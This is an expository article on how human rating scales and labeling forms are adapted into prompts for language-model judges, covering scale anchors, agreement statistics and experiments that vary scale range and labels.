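# Turning Human Rating Scales into Prompts for Language-Model Judges

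## Rating scales, anchors and model judges

A rating scale is an ordered set of categories on which someone records a judgment, such as how helpful an answer is, how toxic a comment is or how faithful a summary is. Developers of language models depend on such scales because much of what the models write has no answer key. Human raters read the output and mark it on a form, often from 1 to 5. This is slow and expensive, so developers now give much of the work to another language model, with a prompt that repeats the questions and the scale from the human form. A language model that rates or compares texts in place of a human rater is a *model judge*. The literature mostly uses the phrase "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) applies the phrase to any use of an LLM to evaluate things against preset rules, criteria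 or preferences.

Human raters and model judges both produce a column of numbers. Whether it is legitimate to average the two columns, or to use one in place of the other, depends on how each number was produced.

### The human form

The core of a rating form is a question ("How well does the summary capture the key content?") and a set of response categories. A short ordered set, usually numbered, is called a *Likert-type scale* after Rensis Likert, who developed the format in 1932, according to *Exploration of Likert scale in terms of continuous variable*. An *anchor* is the wording that defines a point on the scale. Some forms anchor only the ends (1 = worst, 5 = best), while others anchor every point. An anchor can be a single adjective, such as "good", or a description, such as "correct, but leaves out a step the user needs".

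Designers also decide whether to let raters stay neutral, by using an odd number of points, or make them lean one way, by using an even number. *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales*, a set of guidelines for building questionnaires, counts this among the important choices. Designers may also include a "cannot judge" or skip button, and a tie option when raters compare two texts.

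DeCastellarnau (2017), in *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, drew on 88 publications and sorted the design of survey response scales into 23 characteristics. She found evidence that data quality depends on the number of categories, how many of them have verbal labels, the neutral option and how well the numbers match the words. The order of the verbal labels, from negative to positive or the reverse, made no difference, and the evidence on "don't know" options was unclear. Too few categories force people with different opinions to choose the same one, while too many make the meaning of each less clear. People who can write any number tend to make their own categories, often multiples of 5, so a scale from 0 to 100 may in practice have about twenty points. These findings come from people answering survey questions, so they apply to people grading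 texts only by analogy.

The rating form doesn't include everything raters know. Before the real work starts, they may receive example texts with scores and reasons attached, rate a practice batch, and discuss their disagreements. Trained raters get much of their sense of what a "4" means from this preparation.

### The same form as a prompt

A judge prompt usually contains the question, the criteria and the scale, followed by the text to rate and an instruction on the reply format. It can also contain a reference answer, scored examples or a role for the model to play.

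In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students and six models worked on six tasks from the same instructions, except that the models were also told they were experts in the task at hand. For rating the similarity of two sentences, the instructions list four factors to consider and describe only the two ends of the range. For rating answers to MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chat models, they list four qualities to weigh and name five bands, from "Poor" (0.0–1.0) to "Excellent" (4.1–5.0), but don't describe what separates "Good" from "Average", so each rater had to decide that.

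*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) uses a much fuller form for exam answers in German law. Its human graders and model judge share a rubric (a scoring guide that splits quality into parts) with ten dimensions, and the judge's prompt includes a reference solution. Even so, the same words may not give a person and a model the same instruction. A law student has seen exams graded "sufficient" and remembers what they looked like, whereas a model has only the associations from its training and whatever the prompt supplies.

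### One text at a time, or two

In *pointwise scoring*, the rater sees one text and gives it a number. Gu and colleagues list whole-number scales ranging from 1–3 to 1–10, and continuous scales of 0–1 and 0–100. In *pairwise comparison*, the rater sees two texts and says which is better. A form with two options forces a choice, a third option allows a tie, and some forms split the tie into "both good" and "both bad". Others record *preference strength*, or how much better one text is, in words such as "slightly" or "significantly".

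A rater who compares two answers does not need a fixed idea of what a score of 4 means. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models and people agreed more closely on comparisons than on scores. However, a choice between two dreadful answers looks the same as a choice between two excellent ones unless the form includes a "both bad" option.

Pointwise scores are mostly used to report evaluation results, as leaderboard averages or pass rates, and pairwise verdicts are mostly reported as win rates. Developers also use both in training, as labels for a *reward model*, a network that learns to predict which outputs raters would prefer and then supplies the reward while another model trains. Sometimes the model judge supplies that reward directly. If a judge scores every answer half a point too high, the order on a leaderboard doesn't change, but a training pipeline that keeps every answer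 above 4 will keep some it should have dropped.

### How a model judge arrives at a number

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a digit. At each step the network computes a value $z_i$ for every token it could write next and turns these values into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the *temperature*, which the developer sets. When the next token should be a score, the probabilities of the possible scores form the *judgment distribution*.

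Suppose that at temperature 1 a judge gives the scores 1 to 5 the probabilities 0.01, 0.04, 0.20, 0.55 and 0.20. These probabilities show how close the choice between scores was, which a human rater's tick does not. Under *greedy* choice the software takes the most likely token, so the score is always 4. Under *sampling* it draws a token according to the probabilities, so the score is 4 on 55 percent of runs, and 3 and 5 on 20 percent each. Halving the temperature squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to one, which raises the probability of a 4 to about 79 percent. At temperatures near zero, sampling and greedy choice give the same score. The software can also report the mean of the distribution, here 3.89, as a *probability-weighted score*.

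Li and colleagues ran their judges at temperature 1, then repeated the work with two of them, Llama and Gemini, at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. Temperature had little effect on agreement with the human average on the 0–5 scale. The intraclass correlation, explained below, stayed between 0.74 and 0.77 for Llama and between 0.78 and 0.82 for Gemini. Random variation in the judges' scores mostly averages out over 150 items, but it can still make the difference between a 3 and a 5 for a single text.

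Many prompts have the model write out its reasons before the score, so the probability of each score depends on which reasons it happened to write. Software must also find the verdict in the reply. "Response 1 is better" and "The better one is response 1" mean the same thing, and a rule that recognises only one of them loses data. Developers can restrict the model to permitted tokens, though Gu and colleagues warn that this may distort the probabilities.

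### Why 4 is not twice 2

A scale is *ordinal* when its categories have an order but the distances between them are unknown. It is an *interval* scale when each step covers the same amount of the underlying quality. Likert-type scales appear to be ordinal, because nothing on the form guarantees that the step from 2 to 3 is the same size as the step from 4 to 5. Ratios between ratings are meaningful only if the scale also has a true zero. For example, renumbering a 1–5 scale as 0–4 leaves its categories unchanged, but the old 4 and 2 become 3 and 1, so the higher rating goes from twice the lower one to three times it.

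The German law grades have uneven steps. Nagl and colleagues convert a raw score out of 100 into the official grade from 0 to 18. A student needs 50 raw points to reach the pass grade of 4, and the remaining 50 points cover the fourteen grades above it.

Averaging scores treats the steps between categories as equal. Statisticians have argued about this for some eight decades, according to *A Comparison of Parametric and Non-Parametric Methods Applied to a Likert Scale* (Mircioiu and Atkinson, 2017). In the paper's survey of European pharmacists, methods that assume equal steps nearly always led to the same conclusion about differences between groups as methods that do not. This gives some support for averaging human respondents' scores, but it does not cover the case where two kinds of rater space the categories differently.

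### Measuring agreement

If human raters score four texts 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a model judge scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the usual measures of agreement give very different results.

| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1 |
| Rank correlation | 1 |
| Mean gap | 1 point |
| Identical scores | 0 of 4 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.77 |

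The *Pearson correlation* measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Write $h_i$ for the distance of the human score for text $i$ from the human average, and $m_i$ for the distance of the judge's score from the judge's own average. Then

$$r = \frac{\sum_i h_i m_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i h_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i m_i^2}}$$

The formula uses only these distances. Here they are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 for both raters, so $r$ is 1. It would still be 1 if the judge added ten points to every score. *Rank correlation* (Spearman's version) applies the same formula to the ranks of the texts, so it needs only an ordinal scale.

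*Cohen's kappa* starts from the share of identical answers, $P_o$, and corrects for the share that chance would produce, $P_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

In the example $P_o$ is 0. Each rater uses four scores equally often and the two have three scores in common, so $P_e$ is 3/16 and kappa is below zero. Plain kappa treats a miss by one point the same as a miss by four, while weighted versions give partial credit for near misses. Correcting for chance matters most when one answer dominates. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found a median agreement rate of 0.83 between judges and experts across 13 studies. Two raters who each said "acceptable" at random nine times in ten would agree almost as often, on 82 percent of cases, with a kappa of zero. A judge's kappa also needs to be compared with the kappa between humans, which averaged 0.80 for two humans in *Judge's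 Verdict* (2025), a paper that tests model judges first by correlation and then by kappa.

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) splits the variation in the scores by its source. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, write each score as an overall mean plus a contribution from the text, a constant bias of the rater, and noise. With $\sigma_r^2$, $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_v^2$ for the variances of those three contributions, the ICC for *absolute agreement*, that is, for closeness of the actual scores, is

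$$\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_c^2 + \sigma_v^2}$$

The *consistency* version leaves out $\sigma_c^2$, and with it the rater's bias. To estimate the absolute version from $n$ texts and $k$ raters, one uses the mean squares (variation per degree of freedom) for texts, raters and error:

$$\text{ICC}(A,1) = \frac{MS_{\text{texts}} - MS_{\text{error}}}{MS_{\text{texts}} + (k-1)\,MS_{\text{error}} + \frac{k}{n}\,(MS_{\text{raters}} - MS_{\text{error}})}$$

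For the four texts the mean squares are 3.33, 2 and 0, which gives 3.33 / (3.33 + 0 + 1) = 0.77. The 1 in the name means that this is the reliability of a single rater's score; the average of several raters' scores is more reliable. Liljequist and colleagues advise reporting both the consistency and absolute-agreement versions when raters are biased. A consistency figure well above the absolute one is a sign of bias.

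The ICC can be as high as 0.77 for a judge that is a full point off on every text because it compares the bias with the spread of the texts' scores. If the humans had given 2, 2, 3 and 3 and the judge 3, 3, 4 and 4, the judge would still be one point off, but the ICC would drop to 0.40. The same thing happens in real data. On the 0–5 scale, Li and colleagues found that the average model score differed from the average human score by about 10 percent of the scale for both sentence similarity and news summaries, yet the ICC was 0.91 for the first task and 0.58 for the second. Choosing samples with a wide range of scores can also raise the ICC. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) warns that its agreement figures benefit from this, since the 300 samples of model behaviour rated by people and model judges were chosen to widen the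 range of scores. Even so, the ICC ranged only from 0.12 for deference to 0.51 for guardedness.

Which statistic to trust depends on how the scores will be used. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* says that consistency is enough for picking the highest and lowest of a set, but selecting by a fixed score requires absolute agreement. The same distinction applies to texts. With a pass mark of 4, the human raters in the example pass one text and the judge passes two. Nagl and colleagues report both a correlation of 0.76 between judge and human grades and a kappa of 0.60 on pass or fail, because a high correlation does not guarantee agreement at the pass mark.

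### Whether the two numbers mean the same

A model's 4 may not mean what a person's 4 means. A constant offset like the one above is easy to correct by subtracting a point. But a judge might be generous only to long answers, or give a 4 to anything that is not plainly bad, and no single correction fixes that. Scores are comparable across groups of raters when texts of equal underlying quality get the same expected score whichever group scores them. Psychometricians, who study measurement by tests and ratings, call this property *measurement invariance*.

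Human graders also disagree with each other. Nagl and colleagues cite an exercise by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked the same 15 law exams. On the 18-point scale, the highest and lowest grades for an answer were 6.47 points apart on average, and only 42 percent of grades fell within a point of the answer's mean. "A person's 4" therefore stands for a range of opinions, and a model judge can hardly agree with people more closely than they agree with each other unless it matches their average rather than any one person's grades.

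Several kinds of study provide evidence on this question. Comparing published labeling forms with the judge prompts made from them shows which anchors, examples and options were kept, but not how the omissions affected the scores. Experiments that change the wording or numbering of a scale while holding the texts fixed can show that the change affects a judge's scores. They can't show whether human scores would also change unless people rate with the same altered scale. Counts of how often a judge uses each value reveal *score clustering*, the overuse of a few values regardless of text quality, but frequent 4s prove little unless the quality of the texts is known. Studies of token probabilities test whether the judgment distribution contains information that is lost when only a single digit is reported. Studies of pairwise formats test whether judges choose "tie" or "slightly better" for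 the same pairs as people do.

Agreement studies provide the most direct evidence because they compare human and model scores for the same texts, but they rarely explain why the scores differ. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) compared Pearson correlation, kappa and Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa for any number of raters) on the same judgments and found that they showed broadly similar patterns and gave little insight into the source of disagreement. Rating-scale models are designed to identify that source. They jointly estimate each text's quality, each rater's severity and the thresholds between categories, so they can distinguish a strict rater from one who spaces the categories differently. This requires assuming that people and language models are rating the same quality.

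## Published labeling forms and the judge prompts made from them

Papers about language models often include their rating forms and judge prompts in an appendix, so the two can be compared line by line. Because few papers contain both for the same task, some of the pairs below match a form for human raters from one paper with a prompt that other developers later wrote for the same scale or data.

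### Forms for rating one answer

OpenAI's contractors rated outputs for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, from 1 to 7. The form they used is in the appendix of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Its scale has anchors only at the ends, "worst" and "best". The form also has yes/no questions beside the scale about particular faults, such as harmful advice or a failure to follow the instruction, and a Skip button at the top. After rating each output, the contractors ranked all the outputs for the same request, and OpenAI encouraged ties.

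The form doesn't describe a 5, so the contractors had to work out its meaning from the written instructions, which define "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" with examples. OpenAI changed those instructions during the project, having contractors put helpfulness first when they labeled training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A useful answer containing a false claim could therefore deserve a high score in one phase and a low one in the other on the same seven-point scale.

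The same appendix has a second form, for toxicity, which gives inconsistent scales for "continuity" (how plausibly the output continues the input). The opening gives the range as 0 to 2, but the scale itself runs from 1 to 7, and in a later example a plausible continuation gets a 2. Human raters can ask a supervisor which scale is right, but a developer who pasted the text into a prompt would be giving the judge both.

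*HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset of rated answers, has a much fuller form. Its raters scored helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity from 0 to 4, with a written description for each of the 25 levels. A higher score is not always better, since a 4 for verbosity means the answer is long-winded. Safety is pass or fail. Raters could also tick boxes for specific faults, such as "Contains contradictions," and record how confident they were about correctness. They skipped and flagged any task that contained personal information, needed coding skills or was largely in another language.

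Many judge prompts are based on two older forms, SummEval and direct assessment. In SummEval, a 2021 collection of rated news summaries, people score coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance from 1 to 5, with a short definition of each quality. In direct assessment, a standard method for evaluating machine translation, people set a slider between 0 and 100 to show how well a translation conveys the meaning. Researchers then usually rescale each person's scores to a common mean and spread, so that strict and lenient raters count equally.

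### Forms for comparing two answers

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic's crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn, using buttons that also recorded preference strength. There was no tie button. Workers who found two replies equally good or bad were to choose a button near the middle, a small A or a small B, and Anthropic then left out every comparison with the weakest preference. For the harmlessness data, workers tried to provoke the model and picked the *more* harmful reply, so anyone who copies the buttons without the question gets reversed labels.

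For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta also made annotators choose one of two answers, then say whether their choice was "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/ unsure". This gives eight possible responses, none of them a tie. An annotator who is sure that the answers are nearly equal picks the same weakest degree as one who can't tell which is better. Annotators worked from separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. For safety, they also recorded whether both answers, neither or only the preferred one was safe, which preserves some of the information about absolute quality that a comparison normally loses.

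Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two anonymous models, originally offered four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. Visitors ask their own questions and apply their own criteria.

### What raters learn outside the form

For the first *HelpSteer* (2023) dataset, about 200 raters in the United States received guidelines with annotated examples and took an introductory course that ended in a test on 35 sample responses. OpenAI screened its contractors partly by how often they agreed with its researchers, with a soft cutoff of 75 percent. Anthropic talked with its regular crowdworkers daily over Slack, including about hard cases, but otherwise let them rely largely on their own idea of what was helpful.

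Examples can contain rules that are missing from the descriptions of the levels. In one *HelpSteer2* example, the user asks whether a paragraph contains religious comments, "Yes or No". The reply "No" gets a 4 for helpfulness, and a full sentence with the same content gets a 3. Both replies answer the question correctly, so a rater who had only the level descriptions might well give both a 4. Under the guidelines, a reply that declines a task for lack of internet access should also score higher than one that makes up facts. A judge prompt that contains only the five helpfulness levels leaves out both rules.

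### How judge prompts define their points

Judge prompts range from having no anchors to describing every point on the scale. The single-answer prompt for MT-Bench lists qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, then calls for a score from 1 to 10 without explaining any of the numbers. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) uses nearly the same text, but with a 1–9 scale and "ethicality" as a further factor. A template in the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still uses this style, with one score from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity together. If an answer is accurate but unclear, the judge has to decide how to weigh the three qualities as well as what a 6 means.

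Other prompts label the ends of the scale. The 17 models in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) rated summaries from 1, "very poor", to 5, "excellent". A prompt in *Towards the Holographic Characteristic of LLMs for Efficient Short-text Generation* (2026) adds anchors specific to the quality being rated. For "humanness", 1 means unnatural and 5 means natural.

Some prompts also describe a few points between the ends of the scale. The coherence prompt in *Position* (2026) runs from 0 to 100 and describes 0 (not even valid English), 50 (somewhat confused, rambling) and 100 (clear understanding, no sign of confusion), leaving the other 98 whole numbers without a description. The lower half of the scale runs from gibberish to rambling and the upper half from rambling to lucid, and nothing suggests that these distances are equal. *VoirDire* (2026) has judges score research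 papers from 1 to 10 with labels familiar from conference reviewing, including "Strong Reject" at 1 and "Reject, not good enough" at 3. A 2 has no label, so the judge can only treat it as something between 1 and 3.

The most detailed prompts explain what the scores mean. In the UltraFeedback dataset (2023), GPT-4 scores answers from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including truthfulness and honesty, using a description of every level. The Prometheus judge models (2023) take as input a rubric with five score descriptions and a reference answer that would deserve a 5. *ChartAnno* (2026), a benchmark for adding notes to charts, describes every level from 0 to 5 and sets 3 as "baseline acceptability", so a 3 is a pass mark rather than a neutral midpoint. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) gives its two judges complete annotation instructions, with anchors for each dimension of an emotional-support reply.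 In place of the years of training a human annotator would have, it tells them to act as an annotator with "PhD-level expertise in clinical psychology".

### The additive prompt

Yuan and colleagues introduced a different design in 2024, for a model that judges its own answers during training. The judge adds a point for each condition that the answer meets. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adopted the prompt, and its five conditions appear again in *Confidence as a Reward* (2025). In shortened form, they are:

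1. The answer is relevant and gives some information.
2. It addresses a substantial part of the question without fully resolving it.
3. It answers the basic elements of the question in a useful way.
4. It is clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective, and is direct, comprehensive and well organised.
5. It is expertly tailored to the question, with nothing extraneous.

The prompt allows six possible scores, from 0 to 5, although its developers call it a five-point system. Its list of conditions also doesn't quite work as a checklist. Taken literally, the second point goes only to answers that *fail* to resolve the question, so an excellent answer could never get more than 4. The prompt makes sense only if the judge treats each condition as a level that includes the ones below it. It is therefore a scale with a description for each level, even though it is written as points to add up.

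The fourth condition also requires the response to sound like an assistant, which the human helpfulness forms above do not. A correct and complete answer written like a blog post can earn the third point, which applies regardless of voice, and then miss the fourth.

### Comparison prompts

The MT-Bench comparison prompt has the judge choose A, B or a tie. Arena-Hard, a later benchmark from the group behind Chatbot Arena, has five verdicts. Either answer can be "significantly better" or "slightly better", or the two can tie, so the judge can express how strong its preference is. The Arena-Hard judge also writes its own answer to the question before giving a verdict. Neither prompt includes Chatbot Arena's "both are bad" option.

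### From form to prompt

A judge prompt can keep the wording of a human rating form as well as its scale. G-Eval, a method published in 2023, uses SummEval's definitions and 1–5 scale for coherence, consistency and relevance, and adds a list of evaluation steps that a language model wrote. Its fluency prompt instead has a new definition, based on grammar, spelling, punctuation, word choice and sentence structure, and a three-point scale of poor, fair and good. G-Eval then computes a probability-weighted score. A version for dialogues in *Open-Domain Text Evaluation via Contrastive Distribution Methods* (2023), adapted from the original G-Eval prompts, still includes the advice to "keep this document open while reviewing", which is useful to a person with several browser windows but not to a model. *DHP Benchmark* (2024) follows the G-Eval guidelines, and its definition of coherence includes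 the sentence "We align this dimension with the DUC quality question". That sentence was SummEval's explanation to readers of its paper, and refers to DUC, a series of summarization workshops.

These leftovers are probably harmless, but the model-written steps may not be, because they can change what the judge measures. In *DHP Benchmark*, the steps for coherence include a warning about redundancy, whereas SummEval's human raters penalised redundancy under relevance. A repetitive but orderly summary might therefore lose a point for coherence from the judge but for relevance from the human raters.

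GEMBA, a 2023 set of prompts for judging translations, keeps the 0–100 range of direct assessment. One version labels the ends "no meaning preserved" and "perfect meaning and grammar", and another adds two levels in between. People doing direct assessment choose a position on a slider, but a model has to write a number, and it may tend to write certain numbers.

The judge prompt closest to HelpSteer2's labeling form is in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026), which had two models each rate 1,000 of the dataset's answers 30 times. The prompt keeps the 0–4 range and has a slot for the attribute's text. It has no scored examples, fault boxes, confidence rating or skip option, and it requires written feedback before the score. The judge is given a single response, whereas the human raters had two responses to the same request in front of them when they scored each one, so their 3s and 4s were partly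 comparisons.

Meta cut the most from its labeling form. To test how well GPT-4 could predict its annotators' choices, Meta gave the model the two answers and the instruction "Choose the best answer between A and B". It left out the guidelines, the division into helpfulness and safety, and the four degrees of preference.

| Human form | Judge prompt | Kept | Dropped | Added or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
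| SummEval, four qualities, 1–5 | G-Eval and later versions | Definitions and 1–5 range in most cases | Discussion and correction among expert raters | Model-written steps; in G-Eval, a new definition and three points for fluency; in some versions, names for the ends |
| Direct assessment, 0–100 | GEMBA | Range | Slider; rescaling of each rater's scores | Words for two or four levels |
| *HelpSteer2*, five qualities, 0–4 | *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* | Range; attribute text | Second response in view; scored examples; confidence; skip rules | Feedback before the score |
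| Chatbot Arena, four buttons | MT-Bench comparison | A, B, tie | "Both are bad" | List of criteria; explanation before the verdict |
| Chatbot Arena, four buttons | Arena-Hard, five verdicts | A, B, tie | "Both are bad" | Two degrees of preference; judge's own answer first |
| *Llama 2*, choice plus four degrees | One-sentence question to GPT-4 | Choice between two answers | Degrees; guidelines; safety labels | Nothing |

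Developers can also match the human form and the judge prompt from the start. Li and colleagues kept the wording and interface the same for their human raters and changed only the range of the scale. *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a study of harmful replies in Indian languages, gave its human annotators the policy and scoring guidelines written for the judge. Two native speakers per language rated 100 replies each from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severely harmful). Sharing the guidelines removes differences in wording, but people then use a form designed for a model.

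Human raters could express doubt by skipping a task, ticking "Not confident/Unsure" or, in Li and colleagues' study, giving a fractional score, but judges mostly have to produce a number. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* runs the model a second time if the reply contains no valid score, and *VoirDire* discards such replies. *ChartAnno* has its judge choose the lower score when uncertain, which biases scores downward on the hard cases. Its score of 0 also covers both missing annotations and ones the judge cannot assess. A human rater might have skipped the second kind, but here the 0 lowers any average that includes it.

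### One item, four prompts

A rater might use a five-level helpfulness item, close in meaning to the one in *HelpSteer2*, to score a response to a user who asks for a vegetarian dinner for four that takes under half an hour. The model gives a clear, correct vegetarian recipe for four, but it takes fifty minutes.

*A verbatim copy* repeats the human item and adds an instruction about the reply:

> How helpful is the response? 4: it fully meets the user's need. 3: it mostly does, but could be better. 2: it helps in part but misses the overall goal. 1: it is slightly useful. 0: it is not useful. Reply with one number.

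The recipe gets a 3 if the time limit is a detail of the request and a 2 if it is the point. The wording requires only an ordinal scale, but anyone comparing the judge's scores with human scores must assume that the judge and the human raters draw the line between "could be better" and "misses the overall goal" in the same place. People who practised on scored examples may have learned where that line is.

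*An endpoints-only scale* is shorter:

> Rate the response's helpfulness from 0 (no use) to 4 (fully meets the user's need).

Now 1, 2 and 3 have no meaning except their position, and the natural reading is that 2 is halfway between 1 and 3. A judge that finds the recipe three-quarters useful will give it a 3 without checking whether it missed the goal, which is what separated a 2 from a 3 on the human form.

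*An additive checklist* with four conditions keeps the range from 0 to 4:

> Start at 0. Add one point for each true statement: the response is on topic; its information is correct; it is complete enough to act on; it respects every limit the user set.

The recipe scores 3, as does one that is quick and complete but gives a dangerously short cooking time for kidney beans. Adding the points gives every condition equal weight and lets one make up for another. There are four ways to score a 3 and six to score a 2, so the total doesn't identify what was wrong. But each point has a reason that someone can check.

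*A five-verdict comparison* needs a second response:

> Which response is more helpful? A is significantly better; A is slightly better; they are about the same; B is slightly better; B is significantly better.

The fifty-minute recipe loses to an equally good one that takes 25 minutes and ties with another fifty-minute recipe. Two useless replies would also tie. No verdict corresponds to the original 3. A developer who codes the verdicts from −2 to 2 assumes that "significantly" is worth exactly twice "slightly". Someone converting old human scores into verdicts must also decide which of the nine possible differences between two scores from 0 to 4 count as slight, and whether a 4 against a 3 is the same size of win as a 1 against a 0.

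### Changed wording and changed scores

Meta removed nearly everything from its form before giving the task to GPT-4, but comparing the form with the prompt can't show how much this affected GPT-4's judgments. In *Llama 2*, GPT-4 matched the annotators' choice on 58.6 percent of the helpfulness pairs, against 63.2 percent for Meta's own helpfulness reward model. Meta had trained that model on choices collected with the same form, which would give it an advantage over GPT-4 regardless of the prompt, so the missing guidelines may not explain the gap.

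Separating these explanations requires keeping the judge and the texts fixed and changing only the prompt. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) does this by crossing levels of prompt detail with different rating scales. It compares the scores from each of the twelve resulting designs with human ratings of sentiment and toxicity.

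## Experiments that change the wording or numbering of a scale

The range of numbers is the simplest feature of a scale to change. If the range makes no difference, a rater who gives a text 3.7 out of 5 will give it 7.4 out of 10 and 74 out of 100.

### The range of numbers

Li and colleagues had 12 graduate students and six models score the same 150 texts, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The students used the scales in random order, with at least about a week between sessions on the same texts. Students and models could all give fractional scores, so no scale allowed finer distinctions than another.

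The table compares the average human score with the average model score. Each cell gives the intraclass correlation (ICC) for absolute agreement, then the normalized error, which is the average gap between the two scores as a percentage of the range.

| Texts | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 (11.1%) | 0.805 (12.2%) | 0.840 (11.5%) |
| Sentence similarity | 0.905 (10.2%) | 0.878 (11.4%) | 0.928 (8.7%) |
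| Toxicity | 0.862 (13.0%) | 0.832 (14.7%) | 0.834 (15.2%) |
| Moral choices | 0.891 (9.5%) | 0.843 (10.5%) | 0.857 (9.7%) |
| News summaries | 0.582 (10.0%) | 0.463 (12.0%) | 0.567 (9.7%) |
| Truthfulness | 0.565 (15.7%) | 0.404 (16.6%) | 0.476 (16.2%) |
| MT-Bench answers | 0.517 (8.5%) | 0.570 (7.8%) | 0.470 (9.2%) |

Across all the texts, the models agreed with the students best on the 0–5 scale and worst on 0–10, and each of the six models did better on 0–5 than on 0–10. The evidence for preferring 0–5 to 0–100 is much weaker. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama did about equally well on both, DeepSeek did better on 0–5, and Mistral did better on 0–100. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of range. On 0–5, the ICC with the students was 0.82 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for Mistral.

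Two benchmarks are exceptions to this pattern: sentence similarity does best on 0–100 and MT-Bench on 0–10. But an ICC near 0.5 from 25 texts has a standard error of roughly 0.15, so the MT-Bench result could easily be chance. The named bands in the MT-Bench instructions are also tied to the 0–5 range, so changing the range requires new bands.

The human raters account for part of the drop in agreement at 0–10. The six men on the panel agreed with each other less on 0–10 than on 0–5 (an ICC of 0.84 against 0.90), while the six women agreed equally well on both (0.93). The men's agreement with the models fell from 0.839 on 0–5 to 0.751 on 0–10, and the women's only from 0.831 to 0.805. When Li and colleagues reran Llama and Gemini at other temperatures, agreement between humans and models was always higher on 0–5 than on 0–10. But each rerun used the same human scores, so anything unusual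 in how the six men used the 0–10 scale would have affected every rerun.

Li and colleagues also checked whether each model was just rescaling a single judgment. They converted its scores on all three ranges to 0–1 and measured how well the converted scores agreed, this time using 5,497 texts. The models' average ICC was 0.96 for moral choices and 0.95 for toxicity, but only 0.74 for MT-Bench, where Llama reached 0.87 and Mistral 0.48. They published this check only for the models, so the students' scores may have shifted just as much.

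Some of the inconsistency is random, since the judges ran at temperature 1. Newer models vary too. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had judges score the same summaries three times with an unchanged prompt. GPT-6 Luna's scores differed in 25 percent of the pairs of runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5's scores differed in 2 percent, though it ran at temperature 0.

Reducing the number of categories is a bigger change than renumbering them, because it removes distinctions. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for research reports written by AI agents, agreement between human and model graders rose from 0.53–0.57 with three grades to 0.72–0.76 with two, measured by macro F1, which gives each grade equal weight. *ResearchRubrics* attributes the gain to removing the ambiguity of partial credit. However, random guessing among equally common grades would score 0.33 with three grades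 and 0.50 with two, so much of the gain could come from the easier task.

### The order and labels of the points

A prompt that describes every point on a scale usually does so in order from 1 to 5. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), who are not the team behind the range study, reversed this order, shuffled it, and replaced the digits with letters (E to A) or Roman numerals. Five judges wrote feedback and then gave a score, at temperature 0. Two of the four datasets had human scores, BiGGen Bench (2,780 responses) and FLASK (2,001). The other two used GPT-4.1's scores as the standard, so their results show only whether models agree with each other.

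The next table gives each judge's rank correlation with the human scores under the original prompt and how much each alteration changed that correlation. The first number in each cell is for BiGGen Bench and the second is for FLASK.

| Judge | Original prompt | Highest first | Shuffled | Letters | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.569 / 0.553 | +0.017 / +0.023 | +0.028 / +0.006 | −0.004 / +0.003 | +0.007 / +0.001 |
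| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.531 / 0.516 | +0.004 / +0.002 | −0.018 / −0.016 | +0.006 / +0.015 | −0.015 / −0.010 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.542 / 0.532 | +0.015 / +0.002 | +0.011 / −0.021 | −0.007 / +0.007 | −0.028 / −0.007 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.509 / 0.504 | +0.015 / −0.015 | −0.022 / −0.026 | −0.024 / −0.016 | −0.029 / −0.043 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.506 / 0.495 | +0.031 / −0.003 | −0.001 / −0.019 | +0.006 / −0.007 | +0.004 / +0.001 |

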